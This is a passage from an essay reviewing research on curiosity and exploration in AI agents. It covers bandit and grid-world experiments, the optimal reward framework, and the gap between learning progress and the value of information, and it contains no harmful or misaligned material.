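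All of this assumes that an agent judges changes to its goals by the goals it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the possibility that highly intelligent systems might change their goals to something easier to achieve. An agent that did so might drop its curiosity, but it might drop the titanium cubes as well, so this possibility doesn't favour calculation over curiosity. Designers or further training could also remove the drive, but then the agent would not have chosen to replace it.

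A drive and a calculation are also less distinct than the argument implies, because a calculation needs something to maximise, and that can be learning. An agent that values learning for its own sake might replace its impulse with estimates of where it will learn the most. It would then calculate everything and still look at the coins. Efficiency gives the agent a reason to change how it seeks information, but not to stop valuing learning for its own sake.

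The argument establishes that high capability alone does not give an agent a love of learning. It gives much less support to the prediction that agents will lose such a love if they start with one, so a lot depends on what training instills. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every AI will coldly calculate. They think large language models (LLMs) may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for randomly exploring its environment might develop its own instincts and desires about what is worth investigating. They expect that whatever first drives AIs to investigate things they don't understand will probably be neither human-style curiosity nor pure calculation. They are most confident that AIs won't specifically care about curiosity in its human form.

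Someone who predicts convergence on learning-progress curiosity could accept nearly all of this, because learning progress is a much simpler quantity than the human emotion. But they would have to deny that calculation is the most likely outcome for a superintelligence.

### Exploration from task reward alone

If a separate curiosity drive is unnecessary, it should be possible to get exploration from an agent trained only on its task. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) set out to test this in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They expected exploration to emerge under three conditions: the same task comes back often enough for information to stay useful, the agent can remember what happened, and training gives it credit for later rewards.

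Their simplest task was a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chose between three arms that each paid out with a fixed probability unknown to the agent. After every episode, a new set of arms replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so each set lasted n episodes on average. The agent received no bonus for novelty or uncertainty. It was a version of Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, which Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned to predict the value of each action. Its memory held its most recent actions, observations and rewards, up to 1,024 tokens (the units in which a language model reads its input).

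They compared it with two standard methods. The ε-greedy method usually picks the arm with the highest average reward so far and occasionally picks one at random. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each arm's average reward from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then picks the arm with the highest estimate, so it often tries arms whose rewards are still uncertain. In the table, 0 is the average score of a random player and 1 is the score of a player who knows the best arm from the start.

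| Average episodes per set of arms | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

With 30 episodes per set, the trained agent outscored Thompson sampling by more than the margins of error (0.055 for the agent and 0.017 for Thompson sampling). Rentschler and Roberts had expected this because the standard methods are designed to do well in the very long run and the test was short. When they cut the agent's memory to 32 tokens, its score fell to −0.052. Memory size mattered less above that level. The agent scored 0.547 with 64 tokens, and its best score, 0.792, came with 256 tokens rather than 1,024.

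Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without recurring tasks or without memory. But they measured exploration mainly by reward, which can't detect it in the bottom row of the table, because nothing the agent learned earlier can help when the arms change after every episode. Thompson sampling explores by design, and it scored about zero there too. Likewise, an agent that forgets everything would score about zero however much it explored. The scores therefore show that the agent used information when it could, but leave open whether it kept looking for information when it couldn't use it.

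The most surprising result came when they removed the third condition by training a bandit agent that received no credit for reward beyond the current episode. Information that is useful only in later episodes is worth nothing to such an agent, so if it calculated correctly, it would never give up reward now to get that information. Yet it continued to explore and did about as well as before. Its choices were erratic at first and became more predictable as it gained experience.

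Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's estimates of each arm vary with the details of its history in a way that resembles random draws from its beliefs. The agent would then be doing something close to Thompson sampling without being designed to, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. They acknowledge they have no theoretical proof of this. If they are right, the exploration in this experiment came from neither a curiosity drive nor a calculation of what information was worth, so the result supports the claim that a drive is unnecessary much better than the claim that agents will calculate.

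Planning seems to matter more in longer tasks. Rentschler and Roberts also used Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must find a goal without falling into holes and receives more reward the sooner it gets there. The agent scored 0.670 when it received credit for later episodes and 0.408 when it didn't. A memory of 256 tokens was nearly useless here, and the agent scored 0.120 with it. Some agents never found the goal, some found it early by chance and stopped exploring, and others wasted time walking into walls.

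Several features of the design make "task reward alone" an exaggeration. Every version of the agent started from Llama, which had already learned from a huge amount of text, so comparing the versions cannot separate the effect of the task reward from the effect of that earlier training. The training data came from uniformly random actions, so the agent never had to find informative experience for itself. Random play easily covers three arms but would rarely reach a reward in a large environment. Rentschler and Roberts also filled the agent's memory with random play before each test. If any of that play came from the task the agent was about to face, the agent had information it had not sought.

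The experiment had no noisy TV either. The only randomness in the bandit was in the rewards, which mattered to the agent's task. According to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), a reward for rarely seen observations has the same weakness as a reward for surprise, since both encourage an agent to keep a random display running. An agent that cares only about its task should have no such preference, which would be an advantage of having no curiosity reward. But someone would need to add such a display to the bandit task to find out whether a trained agent ignores it.

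### When task reward was not enough

Earlier work suggests that agents learn to explore much less well from task reward when rewards are rare. In *MetaCURE*, first released in 2020, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied simulated robots that had to work out which of many possible tasks they faced, such as which spot to reach or how fast to run, and were rewarded only at or close to success. One method they compared, RL², trains an agent with a memory across many tasks and leaves it to discover exploration by maximising reward, as in the bandit experiment. RL² did well on a simple navigation task but failed on the more complex ones.

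MetaCURE trains one policy to explore and another to exploit what the first finds. The exploring policy receives an intrinsic reward based on two prediction models. One model has to infer the task from experience so far, and the other is told which task it is. The reward is the difference between their errors:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \text{error without knowing the task} - \text{error knowing the task}$$

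If an observation helps identify the task, the first model predicts it worse than the second, informed model, and the reward is positive. If it is pure noise, both models predict it equally badly and the reward is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a noisy region to the navigation task. Late in training, the informed model still had an average error of 1.312 there, but the intrinsic reward was −0.006, and the agent no longer explored the region.

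MetaCURE did much better than the other methods on six sets of control tasks and on two harder sets with a robot arm. When Zhang and colleagues removed the intrinsic reward, performance fell sharply. This is better evidence that the intrinsic reward helps than the failure of RL², which they thought might be due to the way RL² handles uncertainty about the task. Task reward alone would struggle because an agent that almost never reaches the goal in training gets hardly any signal that searching for it leads to reward.

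But the intrinsic reward in MetaCURE was a training aid. The finished agent cannot compute it, because one of the two models used to calculate it requires as input the answer the agent is trying to find. Facts that are the same in every task also soon stop earning the reward, so it does not reward learning in general. On one set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues also found that the exploring policy did better when they rewarded it for the task as well as for information. Their results are strong evidence that bounded learners can need help *learning* to explore, but only weak evidence that a capable agent, once trained, needs a curiosity drive to keep exploring.

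### Exploration in language-model agents

More recent experiments with language models suggest that the result depends heavily on what the task reward includes. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt at a task separately, so it gives an agent no credit for a failed attempt that reveals something useful. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, another small language model, up to three attempts at each problem and had it write a reflection on each failure before trying again. They also credited the first attempt with 0.6 times the reward from the second and 0.36 times the reward from the third.

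The reported gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on Webshop (a simulated shopping site). Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update. The agent received no reward for curiosity, so the improvement can fairly be credited to the new training scheme as a whole, but exploration may not account for all of it. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so the agent has no hidden facts to discover, and its gain there may have come from learning from its mistakes.

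In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues trained language models with three and seven billion parameters on bandit problems with 50 pulls, to look more closely at the kind of exploration that training produces. Some models learned from the task reward, some from a less noisy version of it, and some from a reward for making the same choice as UCB, a standard method that gives extra weight to arms it has rarely tried. The trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even on problems six times as long as those in training.

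However, Chen and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from greedier play. The trained models were more likely than the original ones to stop exploring early and never recover. Even models rewarded for copying UCB often outscored it by exploring less, since they could abandon an arm after a few disappointing pulls.

This may be sound as a calculation. If a task has only 50 pulls, information soon loses its value, and a policy that usually wins and occasionally fails badly can have the best average. Still, the result fits poorly with the expectation that task reward will produce a robust habit of finding things out. The models learned the amount of exploration that worked in training, which may be wrong elsewhere.

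Without such training, language models often explore too little. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of the time on three kinds of interactive task with a limited number of steps. The models often did significantly worse than simple rules for balancing exploration and exploitation, and extra steps helped them only a little. Splitting the steps between several independent runs improved the results, although in theory it should have made no difference on these tasks. An agent that correctly calculated the value of information would not miss such an easy improvement.

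Part of the problem may be that a model can identify the right action and still not take it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) lists this "knowing-doing gap", along with greediness, among the common failures of Gemma 2 models on bandit problems. If so, being able to estimate what a piece of information is worth isn't enough. The estimate must also control what the agent does, and in humans a drive provides that control.

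Other experiments test whether agents explore when they have no particular task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put language-model agents into three text-based environments with no task instructions and asked them to gather as much useful information as they could in 100 steps. A fixed agent then attempted tasks in the same environments, with and without the benefit of that exploration, and the difference in its success rate measured how useful the exploration had been. The paper describes the results as an exploration deficit in current agents. The experiment is a good test of the argument that an agent should learn about its surroundings because it doesn't know what it will need later.

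*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes such deficits mainly to too little incentive to explore, rather than to poor recall. Designers usually optimise agents to finish a given task in as few steps as possible, so the agents often miss details of their environment. An agent that calculated perfectly would behave the same way if it were never going to need those details. If the agent will face other tasks in the same place, it is making a mistake, but its training gave it no reason to avoid it.

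## The case that limited learners need a built-in substitute

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer calculation to curiosity for an agent that can do the calculation. A bounded learner usually can't do it exactly, so it may benefit from a drive that would be useless to an agent that could.

### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

An ideal Bayes-adaptive planner has to consider what it would do after every possible history. If it can take k actions and each can lead to m different observations, the number of histories of length H is

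$$(k \times m)^H$$

An agent that can flip any of four coins has 8 possible histories after one flip, 4,096 after four and more than a billion after ten. With coins, the agent can ignore the order of the flips and track only the number of heads and tails from each coin, but richer environments seldom allow such a shortcut. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, observes that an agent that keeps learning may rarely or never return to the same state of belief, and concludes that agents must generally use an approximation.

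Channel C shows how a crude bonus can replace a long calculation. Suppose each look subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff and the agent may look as often as it likes. The best plan is to keep looking until one face leads by two flips, which earns about 0.94 on average after these deductions. As before, an agent that plans only one look ahead stops after the first flip and earns 0.88.

If this short-sighted agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for each bit of information it gains, it follows the best plan exactly without having worked it out. A second look brings 0.21 bits, so the bonus is 0.042 and the agent looks again. Once one face leads by two, another look would bring only 0.03 bits. The bonus of 0.006 is then less than the penalty for looking, so the agent stops.

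The bonus also makes the agent look at coins like the one on channel D, about 2.4 times each, which loses it about 0.05 per coin. It gains about 0.06 on each coin like the one on C, so the bonus helps overall only if more than about 45 per cent of the coins it meets carry a prize. An agent that can find the best plan for itself gains nothing from the bonus and still wastes time on D.

Deliberation also takes time and energy. If working out the better plan would take time or energy worth more than 0.06, the short-sighted agent is right not to try. But it can't know this without some idea of how much better the plan is, which is part of what it would have to calculate. A designer who knows what sorts of coins the agent will meet can do the calculation once and install the bonus, which the agent can then use for the rest of its life.

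### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, propose a general way to find the best substitute. They distinguish fitness, the standard by which evolution or a designer judges the agent's whole life, from reward, the signal the agent learns to maximise. Reinforcement learning usually treats the two as one. For each candidate reward function, an experimenter runs the agent through many simulated lives and records its average fitness. The experimenter then keeps the reward function that produced the highest average.

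In a 2010 paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the winner as

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here A is the agent with all its limits, R<sub>A</sub> is the set of candidate reward functions, and E is an environment drawn from the distribution P. The agent's lifetime history in E under the reward function r is h, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. In the coin example, F would be the prizes won minus the penalty for looking, and P would be the mix of coins with and without prizes.

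The candidate rewards always include fitness itself, so the winning reward can never do worse than fitness. According to Sorg, it can do strictly better only if the agent is limited. An unlimited agent maximises its expected reward perfectly and has the right beliefs about which environments it might be in. If its reward is fitness, it already chooses the behaviour with the highest expected fitness, and no other reward could lead it to do better. A limited agent maximises imperfectly, so a different reward may lead it to more fitness.

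Sorg admits that this isn't obvious, since an agent that is bad at maximising fitness is generally bad at maximising other things too. A different reward helps when it is easier for that agent to pursue. For example, the agent can get the bonus on channel C immediately, but it benefits from a second look only after a third.

The framework also offers a plausible way for a goal-directed process to produce a curious agent that values learning for its own sake. The agent maximises its reward without reference to fitness. If a designer or evolution rewards it for exploring, exploration is one of its ends, even though they selected that reward only for its results.

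### Searches for thirst, boxes and worms

In the first 2009 experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. It used Q-learning, a standard method that gradually learns the future reward to expect from each action in each state.

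Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. With the best one, a hungry agent received −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards kept the agent so busy drinking that it didn't eat enough.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming to evolve reward functions, written as small programs, for the same problem. The evolved rewards did better than the best reward from the 2009 search, and adding irrelevant inputs slowed the evolution relatively little.

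Neither search could have found learning progress, because none of the inputs to its candidates measured how well the agent was predicting anything. The 2009 candidates depended only on hunger and thirst, and Niekum added only the agent's position and the irrelevant inputs.

The second experiment of 2009 came closer to curiosity. The grid contained two boxes, and food inside a box escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step instead of −0.05 when a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty and was ready when food appeared, whereas an agent with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

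Singh and colleagues describe this behaviour as play and exploration, but the agent received a fixed reward for one kind of event, not for learning, and went on receiving it long after it had nothing more to learn about boxes. That reward resembles the drug that makes people enjoy opening car doors, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to show that such pleasures are useless. But enjoying the means was useful to the agent in the experiment, because it learned slowly and did not know that food was coming.

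In the 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on what the agent had done before. The agent moved around a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and it had no memory of which corridors it had already checked. It planned as far ahead as necessary, but its model treated the current observation as the full state of the environment.

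The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a recency bonus of

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. With the best combination, the agent ate 408.7 worms on average in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5, and one rewarded only for eating ate 1.1. The last agent got stuck because its model kept predicting worms in places where it had found them before.

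The search had again found something other than learning progress. A recency bonus grows back whenever the agent stays away from a place, even if it has nothing left to learn there. This helped here because the worm kept moving and the agent had to keep checking. A reward for learning progress would probably have faded once the agent's estimates settled, and the agent might then have got stuck as well.

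### Different limits, different rewards

Sorg repeated the worm experiment over 200,000 steps and added an agent that kept track of which corridors might contain the worm. He also tested agents whose models of the world were wrong in other ways. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

| Environment | Random agent | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
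|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy World | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the hidden-worm environment, the comparison agent is the one that keeps track of the corridors. It needs no recency bonus and eats about 50% more worms than the agent with the bonus. So the bonus makes up for much of what the limited agent lacks, but calculating with a better memory still works clearly better. In the other two environments, the comparison agent follows the best route that avoids the squares the limited agent can't model.

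The Dark Room lies between two places where a worm can appear. The agent cannot tell the room's two squares apart, so its model predicts that it will sometimes enter on one side and leave on the other. An agent rewarded only for eating therefore keeps entering and leaving on the same side.

Sorg let the reward depend on eating, on how rarely the agent had tried an action, and on how wrong the agent's model had recently been. The best reward included a small bonus, fading with experience, for rarely tried actions and a large *penalty* for model error. The penalty led the agent to take the longer route.

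This is the opposite of Schmidhuber's 1990 proposal to reward an agent for its errors. It also differs from learning progress, which would neither reward nor penalise the agent for staying in the Dark Room. Sorg averaged the errors so that ordinary randomness tends to cancel out, leaving mostly the mistakes the model keeps making. The agent was learning to avoid situations it could not understand. An agent that could tell the two squares apart would have no need to avoid them.

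In Windy World, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the agent's model doesn't account for the connection between the wind and the worm's position. A very similar reward did best there, and the reward tuned for the Dark Room scored 0.0782, almost as much as the one tuned for Windy World itself. Sorg calls this result preliminary, but it suggests that a good substitute may depend more on the agent's weaknesses than on the details of its environment.

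A short life is also a limit, and the best reward for a limited learner can discourage it from learning something useful. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or learn the harder skill of carrying worms to a pond and eating fish, worth 1 each. For lives of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward encouraged eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, because the agent had time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward encouraged eating fish and penalised eating worms.

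### A bonus that fades as uncertainty falls

Sorg also derived a bonus from theory. Its agent keeps a full set of probabilities for how the world might work but plans as if it would never learn anything more. The agent therefore sees no benefit in finding things out, like the caterpillar that considers only fixed plans. To correct this, Sorg rewards it in proportion to its uncertainty about the world's probabilities:

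$$\text{bonus}(s,a) = \beta \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma^2(s' \mid s,a)}$$

Here σ²(s′ | s, a) is the variance in the agent's beliefs about how likely the action a is to lead from the state s to s′, and β sets the size of the bonus. (A second term does the same for uncertainty about rewards.)

On channel B the bonus is zero, because the agent is certain the coin is fair. On C it is proportional to 0.4 before the first flip, 0.24 after it, and about 0.09 once one face leads by two. Like information gain, the bonus goes to zero as the agent learns, however random the outcomes are.

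Sorg proves that, with high probability, a suitably large bonus of this sort makes the agent act almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. The bound on that number depends on how quickly the agent's beliefs improve with experience. This proof supports the bonus much more strongly than a search over a few grid worlds could. But it supports rewarding the agent for what it has yet to learn, not for how fast it is learning. The theorem also assumes that the agent's initial beliefs are correct and that it can solve the simplified planning problem exactly.

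### Later searches

By 2020, researchers were searching much larger sets of rewards. In *Meta-learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched over short programs built from neural networks, memory buffers and similar parts. They found two new curiosity programs that did at least as well as published ones in tasks ranging from grid navigation to simulated walking. One of them measures change rather than learning progress. It rewards the agent when a network trained to predict its actions makes very different predictions for two successive states.

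Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a network to generate an agent's reward from the agent's history so far. In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. The agent stopped exploring even though it could still have learned about other rooms. The learned reward was therefore closer to the value of information than to learning progress, which would have encouraged the agent to keep exploring.

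Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the mix of rewards change during training. In addition to the task reward, the agent could receive a reward for any action that changed its state, a novelty bonus, or a reward for being near the goal. The novelty bonus was

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where N(s) is the number of times the agent had visited the state s, so it faded with familiarity. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best weights at five points in training.

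On both tasks, the schedules from all four algorithms gave novelty the largest weight at the start. In the first task, finding a key and unlocking a door, the best evolved schedule scored 0.744 on average, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. In the second, the best schedule averaged 0.902 and the task reward alone averaged 0.871, but two of the algorithms produced schedules that scored only 0.266.

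These results are weak evidence for novelty. The differences between the best schedules and the task reward alone are smaller than the typical variation between training runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did no significance tests. He also didn't remove the signals one at a time, and the best schedule in the first task shifted late in training towards rewarding nearness to the goal, so novelty may not explain the improvement.

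None of these searches selected learning progress, but most of them did not test it. Singh, Sorg, Niekum and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not include it among their candidates, so a recency bonus outperforming a reward for eating does not show that it would outperform a reward for learning progress. The searches do show that several other substitutes can work, including a reward for opening boxes and a penalty for being wrong. Showing that bounded learners converge on learning progress in particular would require a search in which it outperforms these alternatives across many kinds of limit.

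### What happens as the agent becomes more capable

Sorg tested directly whether a curiosity bonus matters less to a better planner. He reused the worm environment, let the agent see the worm wherever it was, and varied the number of steps it could plan ahead from 0 to 9. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm.

At planning depth 0, the agent moved at random whatever its reward, so the recency bonus made no difference. At depth 8 and above, no reward did better than a reward for eating. The bonus helped most at intermediate depths, where in some cases it improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg expects other limits to follow the same pattern. If so, a built-in drive is most useful to agents that are capable enough to act on it but still too limited to do as well without it.

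Better prior knowledge has a similar effect. Sorg tested his uncertainty bonus with agents that started with different amounts of information about the chance that an action would go wrong. Each agent moved along a chain of five states and had to pass up small immediate rewards to reach a larger one at the far end. The best possible policy collects an average of 3,677 points in 1,000 steps.

| What the agent knew beforehand | No bonus | Uncertainty bonus |
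|---|---|---|
| Everything except one probability | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Everything except one probability for each action | 3,257 | 3,637 |
| Very little | 3,078 | 3,465 |

The bonus added 3 points for the best-informed agent, well within the margin of error, and nearly 400 for each of the other two. Memory probably works the same way, but there is less evidence because Sorg compared only an agent with no memory of the corridors and one that kept track of them perfectly.

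If the problem stays fixed while the agent improves, the advantage of a substitute eventually disappears. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an agent able to calculate the value of information well has no reason to add a curiosity drive.

But more capable agents usually take on harder problems. A million times more computation would let the agent with four coins plan exhaustively for fewer than seven extra flips. Sorg remarks that the real world is too large to model or learn exactly. So even a very capable agent that can calculate perfectly in a small grid may need shortcuts when it does research or explores an unfamiliar place.

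Those shortcuts need not be rewards. In the chain experiment, Sorg tested an algorithm called BOSS, which draws several possible worlds from the agent's beliefs and plans as if it could choose the most favourable of them at each step. BOSS scored 3,657 and 3,651 with the two more informative sets of prior beliefs, about the same as the agent with the uncertainty bonus, but fell behind it with the least informative set (3,003). BOSS encourages exploration by changing how the agent plans, without changing its goal. Another example may be the language model in Rentschler and Roberts's bandit experiment, which seemed to explore by making erratic choices. Sorg accepts that the best limited agent of any design must do at least as well as the best one that maximises a reward.

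The searches also don't account for the computation they require. Testing 54,000 reward functions over thousands of steps each takes far more computation than one agent uses in its life. Evolution or a designer can spread this computation over many agents, but a single learner usually can't. Sorg's partial solution is an algorithm that adjusts an agent's reward during its lifetime, according to how well the agent is doing by the designer's standard. The extra computation at each step is only proportional to what the agent already uses.

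An agent of this kind could acquire a recency bonus on its own, if someone had made recency one of the things its reward could depend on. It should also lose the bonus if it became so good at planning that the bonus got in the way. An agent with a fixed reward would keep the bonus after it stopped being useful, because the agent has no other standard for judging it.

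## Where learning progress and value of information come apart

Learning progress seems a natural candidate for the built-in substitute that a limited learner needs, because it is zero for a blank wall and for static, where the value of information is normally zero too. In other cases the two can differ widely. An agent can learn a great deal that is of no use to it, and it can have good reason to look at something every day without learning anything about how the world works.

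### Facts that no goal depends on

The agent learns 0.53 bits from a look at either channel C or channel D, but only the look at C has any value to it.

The mismatch grows when irrelevant facts are easier to learn than relevant ones. Suppose a fifth channel always shows the same symbol, one of 16, but the agent doesn't know which one, and no prize depends on it. A single look removes 4 bits of uncertainty, and the agent then predicts the channel perfectly. An agent that ranks channels by information gain or by learning progress would look there before looking at C. One such look wastes little, but a world can contain any number of these channels, such as the serial numbers on banknotes.

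Schmidhuber's compression progress avoids part of this problem. An agent that sees a banknote's random serial number only once can't compress it, so it earns no reward. But if the agent keeps seeing the same banknote, it can shorten its record by storing the number once, and it earns a reward for this even though it will never use the number.

*BAMDP Shaping* groups information gain with prediction error and counts of past visits. All three encourage an agent to collect information, but they mislead it when they poorly match the value of that information.

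### Learning that has to add up

Everything the agent learns on channel C is about the prize, but it still gains information and value at different times. In this table, the agent sees a fixed number of flips and then names the coin.

| Flips seen | Bits gained from the latest flip | Chance of naming the coin | Increase from the latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.900 | 0 |
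| 3 | 0.12 | 0.972 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.972 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.991 | 0.019 |

As before, the second flip has no value unless a third follows it. The third provides little more than half as much information as the second, yet all of the improvement comes after the third. A reward for information can lead a short-sighted agent to make the second flip anyway and continue to the third, so here information gain is a better guide than a short-sighted calculation of value.

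Information gain is a worse guide when the agent has to divide its observations between several questions. Suppose there are two coins like the one on C, each with its own prize, and the agent has seen one flip of each. It has two flips left. If it flips each coin once, it gains 0.42 bits in total, but its expected winnings stay at 1.8 prizes. If it flips the same coin twice, it gains only 0.33 bits but expects to win 1.872 prizes. An agent that maximizes information gain would therefore flip each coin once, even though flipping one coin twice has a higher value of information.

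*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* describes a similar effect in the problem of finding the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. When many of the alternatives are identical, it is often better to ignore some of them than to measure them all equally. The paper also shows that, in several versions of the problem, the returns to further measurement diminish once each alternative has had enough measurements. The difficulty therefore arises mainly early in learning, when a curiosity drive is supposed to help most.

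In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Under these conditions, if a larger amount is worth something, the value of information must at some point rise faster than its quantity. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that the information must increase smoothly from nothing, and the agent's best act must not jump as soon as its beliefs begin to change. One consequence is that agents will not buy small quantities of information.

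Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why some information has no value to an agent with finitely many useful acts. Each act is best over a range of beliefs, so information that leaves the agent's beliefs inside that range cannot change what it does.

Suppose the agent has seen one head on channel C, so it is 90 per cent sure that the coin is the heads-heavy one. It is then offered a report on the coin that is right with probability r. If r is 0.8, the report provides 0.10 bits of information but is worth nothing, because the agent would name the heads-heavy coin either way. The report remains worthless for every r up to 0.9. A report that is right 95 per cent of the time is worth 0.05, and a perfect one is worth 0.1.

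The result fails for an agent that is exactly undecided. Chade and Schlee give an example with two equally likely possibilities in which even the smallest amount of information has positive marginal value, because any evidence is enough to decide the choice. This is why the first look at C is worth so much. If C's coin landed on its favoured side only 51 per cent of the time, one flip would still raise the agent's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.51. The flip would bring only about 0.0003 bits, so an agent guided by learning progress would give it almost no weight. Per bit, though, it is worth about 46 times as much as a flip of the original coin.

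So the value of a bit varies, even when it concerns the right question. Radner and Stiglitz recognised that their result depends on how information is measured. Whitmeyer uses measures such as the expected fall in entropy, and lets the agent choose the most useful observation of any given size. Returns to information then never increase, and the first small amount always has positive value. The agent that is 90 per cent sure could get its 0.10 bits from a report that identifies the coin for certain 22 per cent of the time and is otherwise blank. That report is worth about 0.022, whereas the report that is always available but only 80 per cent reliable is worth nothing.

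If we instead pick the *least* useful observation of each size, a small enough amount of information is worth nothing for almost any starting belief. A reward for information gain specifies how many bits the agent should collect, but leaves open whether its observations will be the most or the least useful of their size.

A useful step can also bring no measurable progress on the quantity that the agent is trying to learn. Suppose two fair coins lie under two cups, and there is a prize for saying correctly whether they match. After looking under one cup, the agent still has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and its uncertainty about the match is still 1 bit. After looking under both, it is certain. An agent driven by progress on the match would stop after the first cup. If it were driven by progress on each coin, it would continue, but it would be just as motivated to look under cups that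 have nothing to do with the prize.

### Randomness worth watching

Suppose each day in some town has an independent 50% chance of rain, and the agent knows this. It receives a reward of 1 each day it dresses correctly for the weather. It is right half the time if it gets dressed without looking out of the window, and always right if it looks first. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 every day for as long as the agent lives there.

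Its learning progress is zero throughout, as with the fair coin on channel B, and so is its information gain about how the weather works.

So intelligent agents should not always ignore irreducible noise. The agent can never predict the rain in this town, but it can see when rain is falling. Learning how the world works is different from learning its current state, and most decisions depend on both. For example, a driver who knows exactly how often a traffic light turns red still has to look at it to know whether to stop.

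Knowledge of one kind can make the other unnecessary. Suppose the town is either wet, with rain on 90 per cent of days, or dry, with rain on 10 per cent, and the agent initially thinks these equally likely. If its house has no window, learning the climate raises its chance of dressing correctly from 0.5 to 0.9, which is worth 0.4 a day. If the house has a window and looking takes no effort, the agent dresses correctly whatever the climate, so knowing the climate adds nothing. A reward for learning progress would encourage both agents to study the climate. It would not encourage the agent with the window to look out once it knew the climate, although looking would still be worth 0.1 a day.

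If the drive also counted learning about the present state, it would reward useless observations as well as useful ones. A glance out of the window to check for rain would earn 1 bit each day, as it should, but a glance at a television that shows black or white at random would also earn 1 bit. Statistically, the rain and the television are both repeated tosses of a fair coin. A drive based only on prediction and learning must therefore reward both or neither, and the agent has to take account of what it wants to tell them apart.

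This is less of a problem for designs that add a curiosity reward to a task reward. An agent rewarded for dressing correctly can learn from that reward to look out of the window, even without curiosity. But the example counts against treating learning progress as a general substitute for the value of information, because even an agent with a perfectly tuned learning-progress reward would need some other reason to check on things it already understands.

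### Learning less in stages

A reward for learning can also lead the agent to learn less than it could. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Scott Viteri, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Clark Barrett ask whether an agent that perfectly maximises such a reward gathers the best evidence available to it.

They compare two policies by asking whether the first agent's record of everything it has seen could be converted into a record like the second agent's. The conversion may use randomness, but it can't depend on which possible world is the real one. If the converted record can match the probabilities of the second agent's record in every possible world, as closely as anyone likes given enough time, then the first policy gathers evidence at least as good as the second. If the reverse conversion is also impossible, the first policy is strictly better.

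The criterion doesn't mention goals, but it implies that in any later choice with payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent that uses the reconstructed record instead of the real one loses at most the reconstruction error. Evidence that is better in this sense is therefore at least as good for whatever the agent turns out to want.

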